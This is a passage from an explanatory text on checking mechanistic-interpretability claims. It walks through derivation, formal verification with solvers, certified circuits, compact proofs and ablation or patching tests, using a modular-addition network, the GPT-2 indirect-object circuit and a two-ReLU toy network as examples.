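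These give −0.809 and 0.588, the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the position of 2 on the circle. This matches the expected answer, since 3 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

To turn this position into an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between the sum and c. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.309, and 0 and 4 score −0.809. Repeating this with steps of 144° instead of 72° and adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for each of the others. Extra frequencies, each with its own step size, matter more when the modulus is large. With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly uses five frequencies.

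This procedure provably works. If w = 2πk/P for a prime P and a frequency k between 1 and P − 1, then cos(w(a + b − c)) equals 1 only when P divides k(a + b − c). Because P is prime and doesn't divide k, it must divide a + b − c, so c is the correct remainder. The proof covers every pair of inputs, but it doesn't show that any network uses the algorithm.

To connect the algorithm to the network, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output weights by the matrix that produces the final scores. The result is a table with 113 rows and 512 columns, one column for each MLP neuron. They left out a connection that bypasses the MLP. Omitting it didn't change the network's accuracy but roughly quadrupled its very small prediction error. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the table with an error below 0.55% of its size.

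Each wave in the table reads off some combination of neurons, which ought to match one of the two identities. For the cosine at frequency 14, the combination is approximately

44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The identity requires the two numbers to be equal, and they nearly are. A single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) accounts for 93.2% of the combination's variation across all inputs. The figure is higher for the other nine combinations, up to 98.2%. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores as a whole.

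The identities multiply cosines and sines together, but the MLP block in the middle of the network can't multiply one input by another. It only computes weighted sums and applies ReLUs. Instead of deriving the products from the ReLU formula, Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activations with a quadratic in the sines and cosines of one frequency. This explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Their explanation therefore combines an exact proof about an algorithm with a close but approximate match to the network, which they also supported with ablations.

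People tend to remember the result as stronger than it is. *Case Study*, an undated online assessment, rates it as validated within its scope and says the algorithm accounts for 100% of the network's computation, with no unexplained variance. Nanda and colleagues' own figures contradict this. The assessment also wrongly describes each frequency as serving its own set of input pairs, so that removing one would harm only those pairs. In the algorithm, every frequency contributes to the scores for every pair.

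### What later work changed

Later researchers confirmed the general idea but not that every network uses the same version of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) aims, as its title suggests, to find what the different solutions share, but its review of related work reports that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. The number of frequencies that one-layer MLPs use is about half the modulus, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Another group proved that a Fourier solution maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival. This helps explain why training would favour such a solution, but it doesn't show which solution a given network has learned.

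*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same mathematics in a quite different kind of model, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The task was modular addition with pictures in place of numbers, and the model had periodic features that combine through the same identities. The detailed analysis covers the case where each number has only one picture, which is the case most like the original task. The Fourier account is therefore a good first guess for a new network trained on modular addition, but someone has to repeat the derivation on that network's weights.

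### Proofs about a method

Attribution scores, such as Shapley values, often rest on mathematics that can look like a derivation. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. He required that the shares add up to the total, that players who contribute equally get equal shares, that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, and that each player's share of two games combined be the sum of their shares in each. The only rule that meets all four conditions gives each player the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. To explain a model, researchers treat the input features as players and the output as the winnings.

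Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also rest on axioms. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change to get its score. These scores, too, add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs.

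Both derivations are sound, but they use no particular model's weights, so they only prove something about the method. For example, we can use PREDICT to compare a 40-year-old woman with diabetes to a woman of average age without it, keeping everything else average. Diabetes adds 0.545 to η directly, and its interaction with her age adds another 0.359. The Shapley rule splits the interaction equally between diabetes and age, so diabetes receives 0.724. Converting that into a hazard ratio gives 2.06, but the model multiplies this woman's hazard by 2.47 if she has diabetes. The Shapley value is correct as a fair share, but it isn't the full effect of diabetes in the model for a woman of 40.

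The toy network gives a starker case. With a baseline age of 50, both methods give age the whole score of 0.2 for a person of 60. Now consider a second network:

score = 0.06·ReLU(age − 50) − 0.08·ReLU(age − 55).

The second network's output is also 0 at age 50 and 0.2 at age 60, so age again receives an attribution of 0.2. But at 60 the score is falling in this network, while it was rising in the first. You therefore can't tell from the attribution whether this person's score will rise when they turn 61.

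*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves a much more general result. It applies to any attribution method whose scores add up to the change in output and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify. If the class of possible models is even moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions, such as how the output responds to a small change in a feature or whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore.

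The theorem rules out using the axioms alone as evidence about how a neural network behaves. It concerns what could happen across a whole class of models, so it doesn't show that attribution scores are useless on the networks people actually train. Scores can still be informative when the model's form is known. In a plain linear regression, for example, dividing a feature's integrated-gradients score by the distance the feature moved gives its coefficient exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly, which often works better than a general-purpose score. For the two toy networks, one extra run of each at age 61 answers the question, giving 0.22 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

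### Where derivation stops being practical

The toy network needed two cases because each ReLU is either on or off. Every further ReLU can double the number of cases, so the 512 neurons in the modular-addition network allow up to 2^512 cases. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to work through them all because the network has only 12,769 possible inputs and they could describe it compactly using trigonometry. Nobody could have guessed that description by examining the ReLUs one by one. They still needed a lot of manual work for a single layer, and they had left out the rescaling steps that large transformers use. For some networks whose formulas are too long for anyone to simplify, a computer can prove bounds on the output.

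Merry and colleagues conclude that searching a network for the part to explain is intractable. A small dense network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections. Any subset of them could be the meaningful part, which makes about 1.4 × 10^101 candidates. The count alone doesn't prove that the search is intractable, since navigation software quickly finds the shortest of an astronomical number of routes. But that software uses a precise definition of the best route, and nobody has an equally precise definition of a meaningful part of a network.

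A derivation can check only mathematical claims, because it ends by comparing a formula with the claim. "Lowest at 50" and "the remainder modulo 113" are mathematical, but explanations of language models also use claims like "detects names". No equation defines which strings of text are names, and faster computers won't change that. Analysts can still derive parts of such an explanation, as Wang and colleagues did for their copy scores, but to say that a head copies names, they had to try it on a list of names.

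## Checking a claim by computation

A network can have too many cases for a person to check but few enough for a computer. The computer can run a property check, which either confirms that a stated property holds for every input in the declared domain or returns a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. An ordinary test can find counterexamples only among the inputs tested.

### Three checks on the toy network

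The simplest check is to run the network on every input in the domain, such as the toy network's 41 whole-number ages. The same check on the modular-addition network would quickly show whether it always gives the right remainder. It would not show whether the network uses rotation, though, because a network that had memorised the answers would also pass.

If age can be any number between 30 and 70, an analyst can't run the network on every input, but a solver can still cover the whole range. A solver is a program that takes a list of equations and inequalities and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. To check a claim, the analyst gives the solver the network's equations and the opposite of the claim. The analyst writes each ReLU as a choice between two cases, on or off.

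Take the claim that the toy network's score never falls with age from 40 to 70. The opposite is that there are two ages a and b for which

40 ≤ a < b ≤ 70 and score(a) > score(b).

A solver might return a = 40 and b = 45. The scores are 0.02·10 = 0.2 and 0.02·5 = 0.1, so the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network twice. If the claim is changed to cover only ages 50 and above, both scores have the form 0.02·(age − 50), so score(a) > score(b) would require a > b, which contradicts a < b. The solver reports that no solution exists, which proves the revised claim for every pair of ages in that range, including fractional ages.

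A solver can take too long on a large network because the cases multiply with every ReLU. A faster method computes bounds on the network's output for the whole range of inputs at once. For ages 30 to 70, age − 50 lies between −20 and 20, so each of the two ReLUs outputs a value between 0 and 20. The score therefore lies between 0 and 0.02·20 + 0.02·20 = 0.8. This upper bound is valid, but the true maximum is 0.4, because no single age can make both ReLUs output 20. If we split the range at 50, one of the ReLUs is zero throughout each half, and the bound drops to 0.4 in both. Branch and bound repeats this process, computing bounds and splitting the range wherever they are too loose.

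α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest for neural-network verifiers, works this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's rules. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. They have no such quick test for a report that a property holds, and nobody would notice if every tool made the same mistake, so a counterexample is easier to trust than a proof from the same software.

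### A verified circuit in a rebuilt model

Researchers mostly use verifiers to check that small changes to an image don't alter how a network classifies it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) instead applies solver checks to explanations of circuits. In the main task, the model has to choose the closing quotation mark, single or double, that matches the opening one in the prompt.

D is the declared domain of prompts, C is the circuit, and P is a short program that specifies what the circuit is supposed to do. d(C, x) is the mark that the circuit gives the higher score on prompt x. Somani checked four properties.

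| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | for all x in D: d(C, x) = P(x) | The circuit always makes the program's choice |
| Edge necessity | for every edge e, some x in D has d(C, x) ≠ d(C without e, x) | Deleting any one connection changes at least one choice |
| Invariance | for all x, x′ in D: if R(x, x′), then d(C, x) = d(C, x′) | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same choice |
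| Robustness | for all x in D and all η with every \|ηᵢ\| ≤ ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) | Small changes to the final residual stream don't alter the choice |

R(x, x′) means that the prompts x and x′ differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, r(x) is the residual stream at the end of the circuit, and G converts r(x) into a choice of mark.

Somani verified all four properties for two circuits in a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters. One circuit closes quotes, and the other closes square or curly brackets. Each task had only 128 possible inputs.

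A model the size of GPT-2 small was much harder. Somani searched for a bracket circuit that was exact on one set of prompts, then tried it on fresh ones. The first circuit got 247 of 256 fresh prompts right, and the second, found with more prompts, got 255 of 256. The third got all 512 right, but only by keeping 340 connections and all 144 attention heads. It leaves out so little of the model that it is hard to call it an explanation. The quote-closing circuit from the same round had 17 connections but missed one of 512 prompts.

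Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could check, starting from a GPT-2-sized model with simpler attention and activation functions. Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream, and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select positions by fixed rules. After that, only the weights of those two heads changed. The finished circuit has three connections, from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to head 7.11 (one of the two with a program), and then to the output.

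This circuit passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of mark. Deleting any of its connections changed the choice on 640 of them. The robustness check has a simple formula because no normalisation comes after the final residual stream. The right mark's lead over the wrong one is a weighted sum of the entries in that stream, plus a constant. If each entry can shift by at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the choice is safe if

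lead > ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The smallest ε at which any prompt's choice could change was 0.01515, above the 0.01 Somani had required. This result covers infinitely many changes to each prompt's residual stream, which could not be checked by enumeration. But Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check equivalence. All the checks together took 67 seconds, and exact arithmetic settled every case, so the solver had nothing left to search.

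Somani states clearly that the proof applies to the rebuilt model. It doesn't show that the original heads followed the programs' rules, or that the original model had any three-connection circuit for this task. When Somani removed both heads from the model before rebuilding it, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts by some other route. The rebuilt model keeps that route and also gets 1,256 right without the two heads. So the circuit can do the task alone, but the whole model hardly depends on it.

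This would matter less if people used the rebuilt model in place of the original, since the proof would then at least be about the model in use. But the rebuilt model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is about 11% higher than that of a standard GPT-2 trained on the same data, and the proof covers only quotation marks in 1,280 prompts.

Solver checks can also refute an explanation without changing the model. In another experiment, Somani took a quote-tracking circuit from an existing model and fitted a program that agreed with it on every fitting example. The solver then found an input (an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark) for which the program chose a double quotation mark but the circuit chose a single one.

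### Checking a circuit against its own model

The quote-closing proof compares a circuit with a program, while *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares a circuit with the model it came from, over a continuous region of inputs.

The toy network shows why it is better to check a claim over a region than at a single point. Suppose someone tests the network at age 52, finds that the second ReLU contributes nothing, and proposes the first ReLU as the circuit. The circuit and the full network agree exactly at 51, 52 and 53, but at 47 the full network gives 0.06 and the circuit gives 0.

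Verifiers normally take one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the two. They copy the circuit, fix everything outside it at a constant such as zero, and feed the same input to the copy and the full model. The combined network outputs both results side by side. The verifier then checks whether

|model(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a distance ε of some reference inputs. In a second version of the check, the outside parts are not constant but take every combination of activations that the region's inputs could give them.

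The experiments used four small image networks. A program started with the whole network, tried deleting each component in turn, and left it out if the remaining circuit still matched the model. One version checked the match only on a batch of three images. The other deleted a component only if the verifier proved that the match held throughout a small region around each image.

| Network (number of components) | Robust if found by sampling | Robust if certified | Average circuit size, sampled and certified | Time per certified circuit |
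|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs (72) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs (48) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (31) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing (8) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average. The 100% figures are true by construction, so the finding is in the sampling column. More than half of the circuits that matched the model on their own images failed to match it on some nearly identical image. The comparison slightly understates what sampling can do, because a program that also tried slightly altered copies of the images would probably have caught many of these failures.

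Certified circuits stay small only if the region is small. When Hadad and colleagues made the region five times as wide for the digit network, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 components. As with Somani's brackets, a stricter requirement produced a circuit that included nearly the whole network.

A certificate can also be about the search for a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that swapping a few examples can change which circuit a search finds. They run the search on many random subsets of the examples, include a component if it nearly always turns up, exclude it if it almost never does, and otherwise make no decision. Each decision would then stay the same, with a stated confidence, if someone added, deleted or replaced up to r examples, where

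r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here p is the chance of dropping each example from a subset, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. If both are 0.9, r is 4. The method treats the search as a black box, so it works on GPT-2 small as well as on image models. But the guarantee covers only stability, so a bad search could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

### What "minimal" can mean

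People find small circuits easier to understand, so researchers like to report that a circuit is minimal. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word, using a toy network built from XOR, written ⊕. The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so anything XORed with itself gives 0. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

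Its output is the XOR of all six. The duplicates cancel, which leaves x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its own components is also x₂ for every input.

- A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The full set of six qualifies, because removing v₁ leaves an output of 0.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it. An example is {v₁, v₂, v₃}, although removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm.
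- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components breaks it. {v₂, v₄} qualifies, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither component gives x₂ alone.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is as small as any faithful circuit can be. Here that is {v₁}.

Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit and say that it meets none of the stricter definitions. This is a slip, because the circuit is also locally minimal. Removing any one of the five changes the output (without v₂, for instance, it becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂). The full set of six is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v₆ doesn't change the output.

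Somani's edge necessity amounts to local minimality, so Somani doesn't claim that the circuit is the smallest possible. Minimality also doesn't make an explanation unique, since {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both subset-minimal and share no components.

Stronger kinds of minimality take more checks. In a network with n components, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take about n². A single pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if a faithful circuit always stays faithful when components are added. The XOR network violates this condition, because {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the condition holds if a circuit must pass both of their robustness checks at once.

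Under the same condition, they can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each of these groups, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set of components that meets this requirement. Some of the circuits they found for the digit network were exactly that size.

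These ideas come partly from earlier work on explaining single predictions. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. If a model rejects every applicant with an income below some threshold, an income below that threshold is a sufficient reason for rejection, whatever the applicant's debts. Unlike an attribution score, a sufficient reason is a claim that a computer can prove or refute. But it doesn't describe how the model reached the decision. Finding such reasons is also often intractable, so much of the work has been on simple models such as decision trees.

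### Grading an explanation by the proof it permits

An explanation can be roughly right, but a check that returns only "proved" or "refuted" can't measure how close it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suggest grading explanations by the proofs they make possible. Running a model on every input proves how accurate it is, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of how the model works. A correct explanation should make a shorter proof possible. The grade depends on how much computation the proof takes and how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy.

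The study used 151 small transformers trained on Max-of-K, a task in which the model reads K numbers and has to output the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP block. According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

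| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. It works because the head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the model must be right on the sequence 5, 20, 60, 31 if it is right on every sequence made of 60, a final 31 and either all 5s or all 20s in the remaining places. The proof therefore has to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers.

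The shorter proofs replace parts of the model with the simple descriptions in the explanation. They set everything those descriptions leave out to the values that would most hurt the model's performance. This is a harsh kind of ablation, and it keeps the guarantee valid even if the explanation is poor, although the guaranteed performance will then be low.

The averaging trick shows how understanding can tighten a bound. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but there isn't time to try every combination of x, y and z. Minimising the two terms separately is quick, but it lets each term use a different y. If f is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, while g is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, the sum is always 10, yet the separate minimums add up to 0. An analyst who knows that g barely depends on z can move g's average over z into the first term. The minimum of the first term is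 then 10, and the second term is close to 0. In the table, this roughly doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same amount of computation.

It also exposes a weakness in the grade, since a low guarantee can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody has found a good way to use it. Comparisons are fairer within one proof strategy. Gross and colleagues found that the more closely a model's attention fitted the simple description, the higher its guarantee tended to be, though in the clearest case the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation.

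The greatest difficulty is accounting for how small errors combine. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which the explanation describes well but not perfectly. In the real network, the leftover errors stay small when combined. Without a reason for this, a proof has to allow for the errors reinforcing each other, which makes its guarantee worthless. The toy network's bound of 0.8 had the same cause, but a single split at 50 fixed it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why a network's errors don't add up.

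Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to produce such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations at many layers into one shared set of features. If a layer can magnify differences in its input by a factor of up to K, the error after it obeys

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 at each layer, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error each layer introduces. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives informative bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. An earlier follow-up, on networks that learn group operations, was more successful. There, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

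### Checking each step of an explanation

A compact proof guarantees something about the model's final answers, but it doesn't establish that the model goes through the steps listed in an explanation. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set out four conditions, which they call axioms, for checking this. For each step, the analyst has to supply one translator that converts the model's activations into the explanation's symbols and another that converts symbols back into activations. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

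1. Prefix equivalence: after the first i steps, the model's translated activations match the explanation's symbols.
2. Component equivalence: step i of the explanation, applied to the model's translated state just before that step, gives the model's translated state just after it.
3. Prefix replaceability: replacing the model's first i steps with the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged.
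4. Component replaceability: replacing only step i leaves the final output unchanged.

In symbols, with αᵢ as the translator after step i, the first condition is

Pr[αᵢ(model's first i steps on x) = explanation's first i steps on α₀(x)] ≥ 1 − ε.

Checking each step separately isn't enough, because ten steps that each fail on 5% of inputs could together fail on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues estimate the failure rates from a test set and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This takes little enough computation to use where a solver would be infeasible, but it gives a statistical estimate, not a proof.

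Their main example is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. The input is a logical formula such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and the model must determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Each formula has ten clauses and uses five variables, which allow 32 assignments. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the explanation, the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula against various assignments, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons fires.

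The reading step matched perfectly on the test set if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. Replacing this step changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues tried a simple list of the assignments that make each neuron fire, and decision trees, which can also express that an assignment makes a neuron less likely to fire. The simple lists failed to predict the neurons' states on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. Yet replacing the neurons with the simple lists changed only 0.3% of the model's answers, compared with 1.3% for the trees. Someone who compared only outputs would therefore have chosen the less accurate description of the neurons.

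The choice of translators strongly affects these numbers. To get the low replacement rates, Palumbo and colleagues set each firing neuron to a value well above the firing threshold. Without this boost, the decision trees changed about 25% of answers.

When Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to the modular-addition network, the explanation by Nanda and colleagues passed with no failures. For the middle step, however, the translator treated two states as equal whenever they led to the same later results, so the check was little different from checking the output. When they instead compared the numbers at that step, rounded to one decimal place, the estimated failure rate was 100%. The formula fits the network only approximately, so whether the explanation passes depends on how much error the check allows.

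### What size and complexity rule out

For networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs, checking a property exactly is NP-hard, so unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can be always right, always conclusive and fast on every network. Verifiers therefore leave some queries undecided. Hadad and colleagues stopped each query after 45 seconds of branch and bound, and left out the 1 to 5% of batches for which the sampled circuit's robustness was still unknown. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular network, and current tools handle some image models with millions of parameters.

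Language models are harder to check, partly because an attention head multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its equations can't be split into linear pieces. Somani found ordinary heads in a GPT-2-sized model too difficult to encode. Checking every input is also impractical, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and certified circuits still work only on small models. Researchers currently have no prospect of completely checking a claim about everything a large language model might read, so they have to narrow the domain, simplify the model or accept a statistical answer.

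### Which model the proof is about

Like a derivation, a verifier's proof may be valid but not apply to the software that people run, because the verifier usually works on an exported copy of the model. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the copy can differ from the original. Some export tools record only the operations from one run, so they miss any branch that the run didn't take. The copy may also treat padding differently, or hide the wrong tokens from an attention head.

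TorchLean reduces this risk by defining a model once, in the proof language Lean, and using that definition both to run the model and to prove things about it. Some risk remains because the proof doesn't cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors.

Rounding causes another gap, because verifiers generally prove properties of a network that computes with exact numbers, while real software rounds after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In standard double precision, rounding down, the answer is 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Hardware that runs many additions in parallel may change the order from run to run. The three researchers prove that a verifier can be correct about the exact network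 and still be wrong about the one in use.

Rounding is most likely to invalidate claims that hold only barely, such as a claim that two scores are exactly equal. Somani compared the exact circuit's scores with those from the running software and found that they differed by at most about 0.00000001. This makes it very unlikely that rounding changes any of the 1,280 choices, but the difference was measured on particular hardware, and the proof doesn't cover it.

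## Checking a claim by removing or replacing parts

Researchers cannot give complete proofs about large language models, but they can change part of a model's computation and see what happens. They run the model on an input, overwrite the output of one part, let the rest of the computation continue, and compare the final output with that of a normal run. They call this ablation when the aim is to delete the part's contribution, and patching when the new value is the part's activation on another input.

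*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when they run this kind of test. They decide how finely to divide the model, whether to overwrite a part's output everywhere or only along one connection, what to write in its place, and at which token positions. They also decide whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to interfere with the circuit or with everything outside it. In addition to these six choices, they must choose how to measure the output. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

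### What to put in place of a part

The replacement value matters even in the toy network, whose score is 0.02·ReLU(age − 50) + 0.02·ReLU(50 − age). Suppose a researcher wants to remove the second unit, ReLU(50 − age), and people's ages are spread evenly from 30 to 70. The unit outputs 0 for people over 50 and between 0 and 20 for those under 50, so its mean output is 5.

| Second unit's output | Score at 70 | Score at 45 |
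|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Zero | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mean (5) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Resampled from a random person | 0.4 to 0.8, average 0.5 | 0 to 0.4, average 0.1 |

At 70, zeroing the unit's output changes nothing, but replacing it with its mean raises the score from 0.4 to 0.5. At 45, zeroing changes the score and mean ablation does not. The results differ because the two ablations use different baselines. Zeroing compares the unit's output with zero, which is already its output at 70. Mean ablation compares it with the unit's average output, and relative to that average, the zero output at 70 lowers the score by 0.1. The claim that the unit doesn't matter at 70 is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies the replacement.

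In their study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced a component's output with its mean over a reference set of sentences, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. They used the mean rather than zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the component's usual output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another randomly chosen input. This keeps the natural spread of the component's values and breaks only their connection with the current input.

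Another option, optimal ablation, uses the constant that changes the output least, which depends on how the change is measured. For the toy unit, the best constant is 5 for the average squared change in score, but 0 for the average absolute change. The measure can also hide an effect. Mean ablation leaves the average score across all ages at exactly 0.2 because the rises and falls cancel, although a typical person's score moves by about 0.11.

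### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Removing a set of parts from a model tests whether they are necessary for its performance on a task. Ablating everything except a proposed circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for that performance.

necessary: F(M) − F(M without K) is large
sufficient: F(C) is close to F(M)

Patching works with two inputs. The clean input produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted one is similar but lacks some crucial detail. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input, writes in one part's activation from the clean run, and calculates

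patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is an output. A score of 1 means that this part alone restored the clean output. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an online guide that gives this formula, treats a high score as evidence of necessity and says that it does not establish sufficiency. For this version of the experiment, that seems backwards. The patched run shows that the part is enough to bring the output back in that setting, but it leaves open whether the output would have survived without the part.

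In the toy network, suppose the clean age is 40, which gives a score of 0.2, and the corrupted age is 50, which gives a score of 0. Patching in the second unit's clean activation of 10 restores the full 0.2, so its patching score is 1. The first unit's patching score is 0. With a clean age of 70 and a corrupted age of 40, the patching scores are 2 for the first unit and −1 for the second. These values are correct, because between ages 40 and 70 the first unit's contribution rises by 0.4 and the second's falls by 0.2, while the total rises by 0.2.

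Now replace the second unit with the maximum of two identical copies:

score = 0.02·ReLU(age − 50) + 0.02·max(u₁, u₂), with u₁ = u₂ = ReLU(50 − age).

Zeroing either copy has no effect at any age, because the other supplies the same value. Removing one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, but zeroing both flattens the whole curve below age 50. Patching makes each copy look important, because writing either one's activation from age 40 into a run at age 50 restores the full 0.2. Each copy is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If the network took the minimum of the copies instead, both would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone.

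*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised model. Patching and ablation results depend on different quantities, and without further assumptions neither result limits what the other can be.

### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known ablation study of a language model, Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ann". According to their account, one group of attention heads detects that "Tom" has occurred before, a second group uses this to steer attention away from "Tom", and a third group, called name movers, copies the remaining name.

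They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. To test the circuit's 26 heads, they replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar but don't repeat a name. The gap changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLP blocks running throughout, and the model can't do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are removed. The 87% therefore measures the heads' performance with the MLP blocks intact.

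Wang and colleagues also removed all the name movers at once and were surprised to find that the gap fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads had taken over. This resembles the toy network with two copies, except that some of the backup heads behaved differently before the removal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches parts off. So a model may normally use a part even if removing it has little effect.

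To catch redundant parts that a circuit leaves out, they proposed a completeness test. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the toy network, a circuit that includes only one of the two copies fails when K is that copy, since the circuit stops working below 50 and the full network doesn't. The 26 heads passed for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subset, they found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire gap.

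They also tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Judged by sufficiency alone, it would have seemed the better explanation, but tests on random subsets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit again with different choices.

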